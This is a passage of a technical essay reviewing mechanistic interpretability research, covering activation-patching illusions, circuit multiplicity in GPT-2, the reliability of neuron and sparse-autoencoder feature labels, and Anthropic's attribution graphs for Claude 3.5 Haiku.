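Suppose the input is 1 and an analyst patches in the value from the input 5, along the direction that combines the first and second units equally. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5, exactly what it would be if this direction stored the input. In fact, the information came from the first unit, and the patch moved it into the second, which normally has no effect on the output.

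Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in the indirect-object task. They searched a part of layer 8 that Wang and colleagues had considered unimportant for the task, looking for a direction that encodes the position of the names. Patching this direction reduced the logit difference by 46.7%. When they removed the component of the direction that can't affect the output, the reduction was only 13.5%, and patching that whole part of layer 8 slightly increased the logit difference. They also patched a direction in the model's main channel between layers, where the information should be according to Wang and colleagues. This reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, enough to reverse the model's preference, and removing the ineffective component made little difference.

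Some of the researchers who had developed the search method objected. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) applied the same check to the third unit of the example network, which everyone agrees determines the output. Patching that unit changes the output from 1 to 5. If they first remove the part of its direction that can't affect the output, patching changes the output only to 1.8. The check can therefore reject a correct explanation.

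They also considered the search in layer 8 a failure, because the patch changed the model's preferred name in only 4.2% of cases. They pointed out that a large percentage drop in the logit difference can be trivial, for example if the probability of the correct name falls from 50.5% to 50.25%. But GPT-2's preference in this task is much stronger. A 46.7% drop from the average logit difference of about 3.5 reduces the odds in favour of the correct name from 33:1 to roughly 6:1, which is a substantial effect for a single direction.

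Wu and colleagues are right about the check, but it was not the only evidence. Patching all the activations in that part of the layer did not have the expected effect. This result doesn't depend on splitting the direction into parts, and it is good evidence that this part of the layer doesn't normally supply the model with the names' positions. The two sides also agree on much of the data. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they too found the information in the main channel after layer 8, and hardly any in the disputed place. They mainly object to the word "illusion", because they think such directions reflect real facts about how the network can behave.

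Their own experiments suggest a change to Wang and colleagues' account. Two of the four S-inhibition heads are in layer 8, and they mattered more than the other heads in that layer. But directions in these two heads alone carried less than a fifth of what was needed to switch the model's answer reliably, and the rest was spread over the other heads.

### 15,840 ways to look for the circuit

Miller and colleagues changed the method of testing a circuit that Wang and colleagues had already found. Mahale's *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) studhies what happens when the method of finding the circuit also changes. Its motivation was the European Union's AI Act, which requires companies to document how high-risk AI systems work. A circuit is useful for that documentation only if a second competent analyst would reach a compatible conclusion.

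Mahale studied the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small using different combinations of search method, ablation method, type of altered sentence, performance measure, cut-off for including an edge, prompt style, and random sample of prompts. Every option came from published work, and Mahale recorded the plan and the criteria for success before running the main experiment. One of the seven search methods crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations, or specifications. No circuit met the cut-off in 8,279 of these, and the remaining 7,561 produced a result.

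A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers dominate and how large the circuit is. The flip rate is the probability that two randomly chosen specifications lead to different statements:

F = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / (N(N − 1))

Here n is the number of specifications that gave a particular statement, N is the total number of specifications, and the sum covers all the statements. With thousands of specifications, the formula gives almost exactly 1 minus the sum of the squared shares, n/N.

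| Statement | Specifications | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early layers, large | 3,107 | 0.4109 | 0.1688 |
| Late layers, small | 2,153 | 0.2848 | 0.0811 |
| Late layers, medium | 657 | 0.0869 | 0.0076 |
| Late layers, large | 489 | 0.0647 | 0.0042 |
| Early layers, small | 477 | 0.0631 | 0.0040 |
| Middle layers, medium | 283 | 0.0374 | 0.0014 |
| Middle layers, small | 269 | 0.0356 | 0.0013 |
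| Middle layers, large | 90 | 0.0119 | 0.0001 |
| Early layers, medium | 36 | 0.0048 | 0.0000 |

The squared shares add up to 0.2685, so the flip rate is 0.7315, or 0.7316 with the exact formula. If all nine statements had been equally common, the flip rate would have been 0.889. Mahale had decided in advance to count any rate above 0.20 as unstable.

Of the two most common statements, one attributes the behaviour to early layers and the other to late layers. It is a little strong to call this a contradiction, as Mahale does. Wang and colleagues' circuit starts with heads that detect the repeated name and ends with name movers in layers 9 and 10, so two analysts could both have found parts of it and still disagree about which end matters more.

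Mahale also compared the circuits directly by their Jaccard overlap, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The median overlap across all pairs of specifications was about 4%. Two circuits of 200 edges each have this overlap if they share 15 edges (15/385). Two random circuits of that size would overlap by only about 0.3%, because the model has 32,491 edges.

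Differences in size account for some of this. The circuits ranged from 10 edges to 10,000, and these two extremes were the most common sizes. A circuit of 10 edges that lies entirely inside one of 10,000 overlaps with it by only 0.1%, even though the two don't conflict. About 18% of all pairs combine these two sizes.

The flip rate also depends on size, falling from 73% to 27% when only circuits of equal size are compared. The rate for random circuits is 42%, so Mahale doesn't claim that the circuits are no better than random ones. But the 27% is an average across sizes. With 5,000 or more edges, circuits of the same size always yielded the same statement, while at smaller sizes the flip rate was between 34% and 58%. A circuit of 10,000 edges contains almost a third of the model's connections, so agreement at that size isn't very impressive.

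Fixing one choice for everyone would help only a little. The performance measure had the largest effect, but even if all analysts used the same one, the flip rate would be 59%. The choice of measure also affected how often specifications failed to produce a circuit. The failure rate was 0.3% with one of the four measures and 78% with another. The first measure therefore accounts for 52% of the results instead of the planned 25%, and a more even mixture might have a different flip rate.

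The study covers one model and one task. Mahale plans to repeat it on a second model and has published the criteria for success, but has not yet run the test. Much of the work on this circuit has the same limit. When Wang and colleagues first looked at the next larger version of GPT-2, some of the heads that directly affected the output didn't attend to the two names, which suggests a more complicated mechanism. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, argues that researchers have no clear principles for extending a claim from one model to another. Trott found that heads that attend to the previous word appeared at about the same stage of training in 36 small models, but their location varied considerably. A claim that such heads exist may therefore generalize better than a claim about where they are.

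### Whether different circuits are different mechanisms

Low overlap between circuits would matter less if the circuits all did the same thing. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) present the best evidence for this possibility in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They gave five language models a simple copying task, in which the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and must continue with D. They varied only how common the words were and used an automated method to extract 75 circuits.

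The circuits for rare words were larger than those for common words and contained different edges. These differences do not seem to reflect a special mechanism for copying rare words, because edges that appeared only in the circuit for one group of words also improved performance on the others. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most groups were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between rare and common words also did not disrupt the task. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the extraction method picks one of many equivalent circuits, partly by chance.

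They also checked that their tests could detect two mechanisms where two existed. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue, and confirmed by ablation that six of these used different components for each rule. The tests correctly detected two mechanisms in these models. This makes the negative result on copying much more convincing, although the tests could have missed differences that were very small or inside a single component.

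The equivalence was visible only when they kept exactly the edges in each circuit. Keeping all the outgoing connections of every component in the circuit, as many studies do, raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points and hid the differences between circuits.

If the same is true of the indirect-object task, Mahale's analysts would be describing one mechanism in different ways. Mahale's reply is that the circuits don't succeed on the same sentences. Two circuits agreed, in the sense that both were right or both wrong, on 60.3% of sentences. Some agreement is inevitable. If each circuit is right 72% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on 0.72² + 0.28², or 59.7%, of sentences. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds this level, as a share of the most it could:

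κ = (0.603 − 0.597) / (1 − 0.597) = 0.015

A value of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

This is evidence that the circuits are not interchangeable, but it doesn't show that they are rival mechanisms. A third of them have only ten edges, and circuits of the least accurate sizes were right about 51% of the time, barely better than guessing between two names. Circuits that can't do the task will fail on different sentences. Kappa also stayed below 0.05 for the larger circuits, which were right up to 95% of the time, and this is stronger evidence. But two circuits could still share a mechanism and make different mistakes because each is missing different supporting parts.

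The two studies also varied different things, so both results could be correct. Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the words and kept the extraction method, while Mahale mostly changed the method. One way to check would be to apply Bayat Makou and colleagues' tests to pairs of Mahale's circuits that are equally large and do the task well. If the circuits share a mechanism, a common core should be enough to produce nearly all of their performance, and activations from one should work in the other.

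## Feature labels: naming a feature from the examples that activate it most

Researchers tested the names in the indirect-object circuit, such as "name mover", with experiments that could have proved them wrong. But a language model has too many parts to test each one this way. Researchers usually name a neuron or feature by looking for what its most strongly activating dataset examples have in common, and since 2023 they have often had another language model write the name. Anyone who searches a model for a concept or tries to read a circuit has to rely on these labels.

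### From top examples to a score

A researcher runs the model on a large collection of text and records the feature's activation on every token, which is a word or part of a word. A person or a language model reads the passages with the highest activations and writes a short label, such as "days of the week". To score the label, someone who has seen only the label predicts where the feature will be active, and the researcher compares the predictions with the actual activations.

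Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, compared 18 ways of making this comparison. Two of the simplest are

recall = (active passages that fit the label) / (all active passages)

precision = (active passages that fit the label) / (all passages that fit the label)

Suppose the researcher has 10,000 passages, and the feature is active on 200 of them.

| | Mentions a day of the week | Doesn't mention one |
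|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 120 | 80 |
| Feature inactive | 280 | 9,520 |

The 20 strongest examples all mention Saturday or Sunday, so the label "days of the week" fits every one. But the feature is active on 120 passages that mention Saturday or Sunday, weakly active on 80 about picnics and holidays, and inactive on 280 that mention only Monday to Friday. The label's recall is therefore 120/200, or 60%, and its precision is 120/400, or 30%. The label "Saturday or Sunday" fits the top examples equally well and has the same recall, but its precision is 100% because the feature is active on all 120 passages that mention those days. The F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), is 0.40 for "days of the week" and 0.75 for "Saturday or Sunday".

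Passages that activate the feature more weakly would show what else activates it. To learn whether the label is too broad, the researcher needs passages that fit the label, whether or not the feature is active on them. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that perhaps the most common evaluation, which shows people the top inputs and asks whether the label fits, measures only recall, so a label as broad as "text" would get a perfect score.

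### A neuron with three meanings

When Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues tried to confirm their own labels for neurons in the last layer of BERT, they found how misleading top examples can be (*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, 2021). Among questions from Quora, the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, they began with a date and described historical events. Among sentences from novels, they described people taking things out of briefcases, pockets and coats. Someone who had used only one of these collections would have had a clear label and no reason to doubt it.

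To see how common this was, annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Each set contained a neuron's top examples, the top examples for a random direction, or random sentences, and the annotators didn't know which. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, compared with 14% of the sets of random sentences. On average, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns across four collections of text.

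The random directions served as a null baseline, and 82% of their sets of top sentences had a pattern. A clear theme in a neuron's top sentences is therefore no evidence that the neuron is more meaningful than an arbitrary direction.

Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the effect mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. It places similar sentences close together and each collection of sentences in its own region, so the ten sentences furthest along any direction are likely to come from the same cluster. Similarly, the ten northernmost restaurants in Italy might all serve dumplings, and the ten northernmost in Egypt might all serve fish, even though north doesn't represent a type of food. The annotators also differed in how readily they saw patterns, from about one for every two directions to more than three.

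The neurons did carry some consistent information, but the top ten sentences were a poor way to find it. For 1.9% of pairs of a neuron and a common word, the word became steadily more or less frequent in all four collections as the neuron's activation rose. By chance, about 1.7% of pairs would show such a trend in one collection, and almost none would show it in all four.

Some labels may be less exposed to the problem. The study used BERT's summary of each whole sentence, which reflects many properties at once. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons that promote one particular next word should behave more consistently. It also took their top examples from a varied collection, so that each set covered at least two kinds of text. This is a sensible precaution, though two kinds of text may still share a bias.

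### GPT-4 labels the neurons of GPT-2

In 2023 Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated the procedure at OpenAI. As Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe it in *Automated Interpretability*, one model reads a series of tokens with a neuron's activations and writes a short explanation of what activates the neuron. Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to label about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 then received the label and some text without the activations, and had to simulate them. The score is the correlation between the real activations a and the simulated ones s:

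score = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²)

Suppose a passage has five words, including "Saturday" and "Tuesday". The weekend feature's activations are 9 on "Saturday", 1 on "Tuesday" and 0 on the rest. Given the label "days of the week", the simulator predicts 10 for both days and 0 for the rest, and the label scores 0.70. If the passage had not contained "Tuesday", the same label would have scored 1.

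About 1,700 neurons, or 0.6%, had labels that scored at least 0.8. OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority of the labels scored poorly and that GPT-4 wrote worse labels than people did. Scores rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its labels based on the neuron's responses to them. Labelling so many neurons and reporting the failures left little room for cherry-picking. Bills and colleagues also noticed that the labels were overly broad, a fault their score was badly suited to detect.

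An inaccurate label can score well because of how the test passages are chosen. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, explain that each score came from ten passages, five with top activations and five chosen at random. They imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000" but is labeled "years 2000 and 2001". The label's precision could be as low as 50%, but the score drops only if "2001" appears in one of the five random passages. If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance of this is about 0.5%.

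Oikarinen and colleagues tested this weakness. They took correct labels for neurons in several image and language models and made each one too broad by adding random inputs until it covered twice as many, which should lower any sound score. The correlation over a representative sample fell for 99.9% of neurons, but over a mixture of top-activating and random inputs it fell for only 60%. Five of the 18 measures, including F1 and ordinary correlation, reliably detected both labels that were too broad and labels that were too narrow.

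### Testing the best GPT-4 labels

Huang and colleagues audited 300 of the 1,700 highest-scoring labels, chosen at random. To look for false positives, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted each label and put them into sentences. To look for false negatives, they searched a large body of text for words that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether these fitted the label. They checked the resulting sentences by hand.

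Average precision was 64% and average recall 50%. One neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" and to a word in a sentence about Philadelphia, but not to "Thursday". The mean F1 score was 0.56, compared with zero when Huang and colleagues paired labels with random neurons, so the labels were informative. But among these 300, higher simulation scores did not go with higher F1 scores (the correlation was −0.1).

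The exact figures depend on Huang and colleagues' debatable choice to count any activation above zero. A higher cut-off would probably raise recall, because trivial responses to unrelated words would no longer count as errors, and lower precision, because trivial responses to words that fit would no longer count as successes. Either way, the audit refutes the claim that these neurons respond to everything their labels describe and nothing else.

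It is less clear that every label made that claim. More than 30% of the labels contained the phrase "related to", and others had the form "punctuation, specifically periods". If a neuron with that punctuation label responds to a question mark, people can disagree about whether the label is wrong. Huang and colleagues suggest that a formal language, such as a programming language, might be better for explanations. It would be simpler to publish each label with a list of test words, marked according to whether the neuron should respond to them.

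They also tested whether the model uses the neurons as their labels suggest. In one kind of task, the model completes "The year after 2023 is" while the researchers replace certain neurons' activations with those from "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons encode the year, the answer should change from 2024 to 2001. The researchers chose neurons by their GPT-4 labels, at random, or by how closely their activations tracked the relevant words.

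Neurons chosen by label had about as much effect as random ones, except for numbers. Neurons that tracked the relevant words had much more effect, which shows that the tasks could detect neurons that mattered and that choosing by label had missed them. This is strong evidence against using the labels to decide which neurons to edit, but weaker evidence about whether a label correctly describes what activates a neuron. Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer as predicted, so even a perfectly labelled neuron might not have done so.

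### Sparse autoencoders and their labels

If a neuron responds to several unrelated things, no short label will fit it well. Sparse autoencoders try to avoid this by labelling directions instead. An autoencoder approximates the list of activations in a layer, x, as a sum of directions dⱼ, each multiplied by a number zⱼ that says how active that feature is:

x ≈ x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

One part of the autoencoder, the encoder, calculates the z's from x, and another, the decoder, contains the directions. In the simplest version, training reduces the sum

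‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ),

where the z's can't be negative and λ sets the price of activity. Suppose x is (3, 4) and the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can reproduce x exactly by giving the first two directions activities of 3 and 4, at a price of 7λ, or by giving the third an activity of 5, at a price of 5λ. It will learn to use the third alone. The hope is that directions which make such economical descriptions possible are the ones the network itself uses.

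Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI applied it to GPT-4. Autoencoders can produce millions of features, far too many to label by hand, so researchers turned to automated labels and the simulation score. According to Oikarinen and colleagues, Anthropic's main papers on the method again mixed top-activating and random passages.

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), who were among the method's developers, checked whether using the top examples had inflated their features' scores. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, they repeated the scoring with random passages alone and concluded that the top examples did not account for the high scores. They expected this test to put their own features at a disadvantage, because those features are active less often than the alternatives and so appear in fewer random passages. They also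 found that individual units in the model's main channel between layers were no easier to interpret than random directions, much as Bolukbasi and colleagues had found in BERT.

A good label for an autoencoder's feature may still describe something that the network doesn't use as a unit. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. In one case, they trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on a layer of Llama 3 8B, and only 30% of the features appeared in both runs. The rest may have accurate labels too, but they can't all belong to one correct list of the network's parts.

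### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) made the comparison for autoencoders that Adebayo and colleagues had made for saliency maps. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers that had the same average and spread as the originals.

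A version of Llama 3.1 labelled 100 random features from each autoencoder. It then used each label to predict whether the words marked in a passage would activate the feature, a task called fuzzing. The score is the chance that it rates a correct marking above an incorrect one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

In many settings, the features of models with random weights scored about as well as those of trained models. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave a trained model fresh noise in place of each word, so that the same word looked different every time. The scores fell almost to chance, which shows that the labels had to describe some regularity to score well. Models with random weights evidently have such regularities too.

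The labels help explain this. One feature in an untrained network was active on the word "papers" and was accurately labeled in roughly those terms. Another, in a network with random weights, was active on "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark, but its label described nouns for people or entities that possess or have authority over something. Critics of hand-picked examples had warned about stories like the "Stark" label.

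The usual defence is that a random network preserves much of the structure of its input, as the randomized BERT did with film reviews. Suppose z is a long list that is zero except for the entries for a few words or concepts, and the input to a layer is x = Dz, where the columns of D are their directions. A layer that multiplies by random weights W produces

Wx = W(Dz) = (WD)z.

The same entries of z are still active, and only their directions have changed, so an autoencoder can find them again. Real layers include steps this equation omits, but Heap and colleagues' experiments with simple random networks suggest that those steps also preserve the structure or even sharpen it. A feature for "papers" in a random network is therefore real, unlike the active spots in the dead salmon's brain.

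Heap and colleagues largely accept this defence. They object to treating a high average score as evidence that an autoencoder has found something the model learned, because a label can be true of a feature that exists before the model's training begins.

They also found a difference that the scores had missed. For each feature, they calculated how its activity was distributed over different tokens:

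H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is each token's share of the activity in the top examples. A feature that is active only on "papers" has H = 0, and one that is equally active on eight tokens has H = 3. In random networks, most features were active on one or a few tokens. In trained networks, activity became more spread out in later layers, and some features with widely spread activity still had labels that scored well. Such features are much better evidence of learning than the average score, although a feature could also spread over many tokens without being abstract.

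The scores do sometimes differ between trained and random models. Anthropic's researchers found in 2023 a clear difference between a trained one-layer model and a random one, and Heap and colleagues saw a larger gap in their smallest models than in their largest. But researchers need automated labels most for the largest models.

### Autoencoders with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues left the language model as trained and randomized part of the autoencoder instead. Most of their experiments used Google's Gemma 2 2B and autoencoders with 73,728 features. In one version, they fixed the encoder's weights at their random starting values, so the autoencoder could adjust how strong a signal each feature needed but not what kind of signal it responded to. In another, they fixed the decoder's directions. In a third, called soft-frozen,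 each decoder direction could move as long as its cosine similarity to its starting value stayed at least 0.8.

Korznikov and colleagues found that the soft-frozen version did almost as well as a fully trained autoencoder. Its labels had an average accuracy of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the trained one. When they tested how well the single most informative feature could identify a concept, such as a text's topic, the soft-frozen version scored 0.69 and the trained one 0.72. The researchers conclude that current measures are not enough to show that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features.

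These near-ties are weaker evidence than they look, because a soft-frozen autoencoder can still learn a lot. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine similarity of about 0.02. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting value can still reach 0.6 with any chosen direction perpendicular to that starting value. More importantly, training could freely change the encoder, which determines when a feature is active, and the label describes when the feature is active. Korznikov and colleagues chose this design because they had noticed that the directions in ordinary autoencoders also stay near their starting values. Given that observation, the result suggests that the directions need little training, not that random features can be labeled well.

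The fixed encoder, a better baseline for labels, did much worse. About 30% of its features had labels with an accuracy above 0.7, where guessing would give 0.5. That is still enough features for a researcher to fill a page with convincing examples. One feature, either fixed-encoder or soft-frozen, was labeled "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals".

Korznikov and colleagues also tested four kinds of autoencoder on artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When all features were equally common, three of the four reproduced about 67% of the variation in the data but found almost none of the features, and one of those three found only 3. The fourth kind, which always keeps the same number of features active, found 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as they probably are in language, the fourth kind found only 43%, and the others found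 7% to 9%. An autoencoder can therefore reproduce activations quite well with the wrong features, and a label can accurately describe one of those features.

### The missing refusal feature

Real models have no such answer key, but researchers sometimes know one direction that an autoencoder ought to find. Lee and colleagues' example of a refusal feature that failed on ordinary web text comes from such work, though their summary differs somewhat from the original experiment. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane and colleagues (2024) trained two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the same small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, one using web text and the other using conversations with chatbots. They then tested how well each could represent refusal.

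Earlier research had found a "refusal direction", the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. A single feature from the chat autoencoder matched this direction so closely that it took more than 32 features from the web autoencoder to match it better. The most relevant chat feature was active at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. The web feature that contributed most was often active at the end of the chatbot's answers and had no obvious connection to refusal. Another web feature seemed to concern harm in general and was active on words such as "bomb".

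Kissane and colleagues suspect that harmful instructions are too rare in web text for an autoencoder trained on it to devote one of its 32,768 features to them. Someone who searched that autoencoder's labels for refusal might find nothing and wrongly conclude that the model had no such feature. This risk is different from that of a false label, such as "questions about songs" for BERT's neuron 221, because the experiment didn't show that an existing label failed on new text.

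The experiment covered one small model, with one autoencoder for each kind of text, and Kissane and colleagues interpreted the features by looking briefly at their top examples. But other work is consistent with their result. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) used a range of datasets to test features for whether a question is answerable. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites this study as evidence that autoencoders often fail to generalize.

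### Steering and current labelling pipelines

Defenders of feature labels can also appeal to steering, in which researchers raise or lower a feature's activity and watch what the model does. If raising a feature labelled "weekend" makes the model write about Saturdays, the label has passed a test that top examples can't provide. Lee and colleagues mention a case in which researchers improved a model's results on programming tasks involving regular expressions, a notation for patterns in text, by adjusting features related to them. But their complaint about inconsistent effects applies to steering too, and a feature may influence an output without responding to the inputs its label describes. Steering therefore supplements the other tests but can't replace them.

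Causal tests also need baselines. Korznikov and colleagues ran a test that encodes the word "Paris" as features and replaces some of their values with those from "Tokyo". The edit succeeds if the model then places Paris in Japan but still associates the city with French. The fully trained autoencoder scored about 0.72 and the soft-frozen one 0.73, while autoencoders with a completely fixed encoder or decoder scored around 0.6. These scores aren't evidence for or against any labels, because a training procedure chose which features to swap without using the labels. To test labels, researchers would have to choose the features by label, as Huang and colleagues did with neurons.

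The labelling pipeline that Korznikov and colleagues used in 2026 follows established methods and corrects some of their earlier faults. They chose 200 features at random from those that were ever active, which prevents cherry-picking. For each feature, GPT-4o-mini wrote a label based on up to 15 top examples. A separate copy then used the label to predict which of 100 other passages would activate the feature. Fifty of these were random passages that did not activate it. The other 50 did, at strengths from across the whole range, so a label that fits only the strongest activations will score lower.

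A label that is too broad may lose hardly any accuracy. Suppose the weekend feature is active on the 120 passages that mention Saturday or Sunday and on nothing else. The label "days of the week" correctly predicts all 50 active passages. Of the 9,880 inactive passages, only 280 mention a weekday, so the label wrongly predicts activity on an average of about 1.4 of the 50 inactive passages chosen at random. Its accuracy is 98.6%, though its precision across all 10,000 passages is still 30%.

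Using more random passages would make this score more precise but would not correct it. To correct it, the pipeline would need to include passages that fit the label but don't activate the feature, such as sentences about Tuesday. Huang and colleagues' method supplies such passages by generating sentences from the label. A model can also supply them by looking for counterexamples, as GPT-4 did for OpenAI in 2023.

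## Attribution graphs: selected case studies of large language models

A label describes one feature, but explaining how a language model reaches an answer requires connecting many. In March 2025 Anthropic published a method for doing this in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, at the time Anthropic's lightweight commercial model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They acknowledge that their case studies are selected successes, so their work is a good test of how far the charge of cherry-picking depends on what researchers claim.

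### Replacing part of the model

Besides its attention heads, a transformer has layers called MLPs, which process the information at each position in a text. Ameisen and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to imitate the MLPs. Instead of reproducing activations, a transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, so its features can take over the MLP's part of the calculation. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones:

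ŷ_L = Σ_k≤L W_k→L a_k

Here ŷ_L approximates the MLP output in layer L, a_k lists the activations of the features in layer k, and W_k→L contains the learned weights from layer k to layer L. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which an average of 235 were active on each token, and its reconstruction error was 21.7%.

Replacing all the MLPs at once gives a rough copy of the model, because errors build up from layer to layer. Ameisen and colleagues tested such a copy of an 18-layer research model. Although the transcoder's error was only 11.5%, the copy's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. They excluded prompts where the original was wrong or more than 80% confident.

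To study a particular prompt, they therefore build a local replacement model. It keeps the original model's attention patterns on that prompt and adds an error term at each position and layer to make up for whatever the transcoder missed. Its output then matches the original's exactly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the outputs match because the error terms correct the transcoder's failures. The match is therefore no evidence that the features explain anything.

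### From a graph to a diagram

In the local model, a feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier features and error terms. The contribution of source s to target t is

A = a_s × w,

where a_s is the source's activity and w is the weight between them. An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows.

In one example, Lindsey and colleagues prompted Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". Suppose a "say Austin" feature has three inputs: a "Texas" feature with an activity of 4 and a weight of 0.5, a "say a capital" feature with an activity of 3 and a weight of 1, and an error term of 1. The total input is 2 + 3 + 1 = 6, and the error term leaves a sixth of it unexplained. If a researcher changes the activity of "Texas" from 4 to −4, the graph predicts that the total will fall to −2 + 3 + 1 = 2.

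A graph for even a short prompt can have millions of arrows. A program prunes it to the nodes that most influence the output. This typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and a fifth of the explained behaviour, but leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. Researchers then label the features, combine related ones by hand into groups called supernodes, and draw a diagram with a handful of boxes. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping but found no method that was good enough. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) has since proposed one that would reduce the manual work.

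Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the model's behaviour the final diagrams explain, because the diagrams leave out parts that are necessary but "boring", such as features that indicate a prompt is about mathematics. A diagram is therefore a hypothesis, which the researchers test by changing the features' activity in the original model. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

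### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to complete a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's most likely second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It might have written this line word by word and looked for a rhyme only at the end, or it might have chosen "rabbit" before it began the line.

The attribution graph for "rabbit" contained features for "rabbit" and "habit" that were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. The researchers had expected the model to improvise, choosing a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. If these features are a plan, changing them should change how the line ends, and probably also the words that lead up to the ending.

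| Intervention | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "rabbit" at the line break | The line is reworded to end in "habit" |
| Suppress "rabbit" and "habit" and inject "green", at one position at a time | The last word changes only if the intervention is at the line break |
| Inject "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems | The line ends in the injected word in 70% of cases |

If each word was injected once per poem, 70% is 35 of 50 lines. One poem began with the moon's gentle light, and Haiku's original second line ended in "night". With "green" injected, the line became "Upon the meadow's verdant green." It no longer rhymes, but it makes sense and leads naturally to its last word. If the injection had simply made Haiku more inclined to say "green", the word would more likely have appeared at the start of the line. The counting may have been generous, though, since one published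 success for "rabbit" ends in "hare".

The 70% result shows that Haiku can use a planned word when someone supplies one. It doesn't measure how often Haiku plans, since the model could have this ability even if it rarely produced a planned word itself. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. In the other half, Haiku may have improvised, or the transcoder may have had no feature for the word.

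The experiment on position is also less informative than it looks, because the "rabbit" and "habit" features were active only at the line break, leaving nothing to suppress elsewhere. Only injecting "green" tested whether position mattered, because it could have worked at other positions.

### Judgement and risk

Researchers use their judgement to choose the prompt, the labels, the groups, the part of the graph to show, the strength of the intervention, and the range of layers to intervene in. Ameisen and colleagues typically tried several ranges and used the one with the largest effect. Within the chosen range, some effects on other features agree with the graph automatically because of how the intervention works. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge this and treat changes in the model's answers as the most important evidence.

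Those changes could easily have failed to appear. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before measuring the effects of interventions, so they could not redraw a diagram to fit the results. They also tried to run these experiments only after choosing their case studies, which reduced the risk of keeping only the cases where the intervention worked. But they did not preregister their hypotheses or compare them blind, and they set no threshold for success.

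An arithmetic example shows how easily a result can be overinterpreted. Haiku correctly answers 95 to 36 + 59. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, it answered 98, as if it had computed the last digit from 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues reported both results and warned readers to treat the 98 with some skepticism.

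The researchers also ran tests across many graphs. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. They then made the same changes in the local replacement model and in the original. The effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers, so a single arrow in a diagram is more trustworthy than a long chain of arrows.

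### One prompt in four

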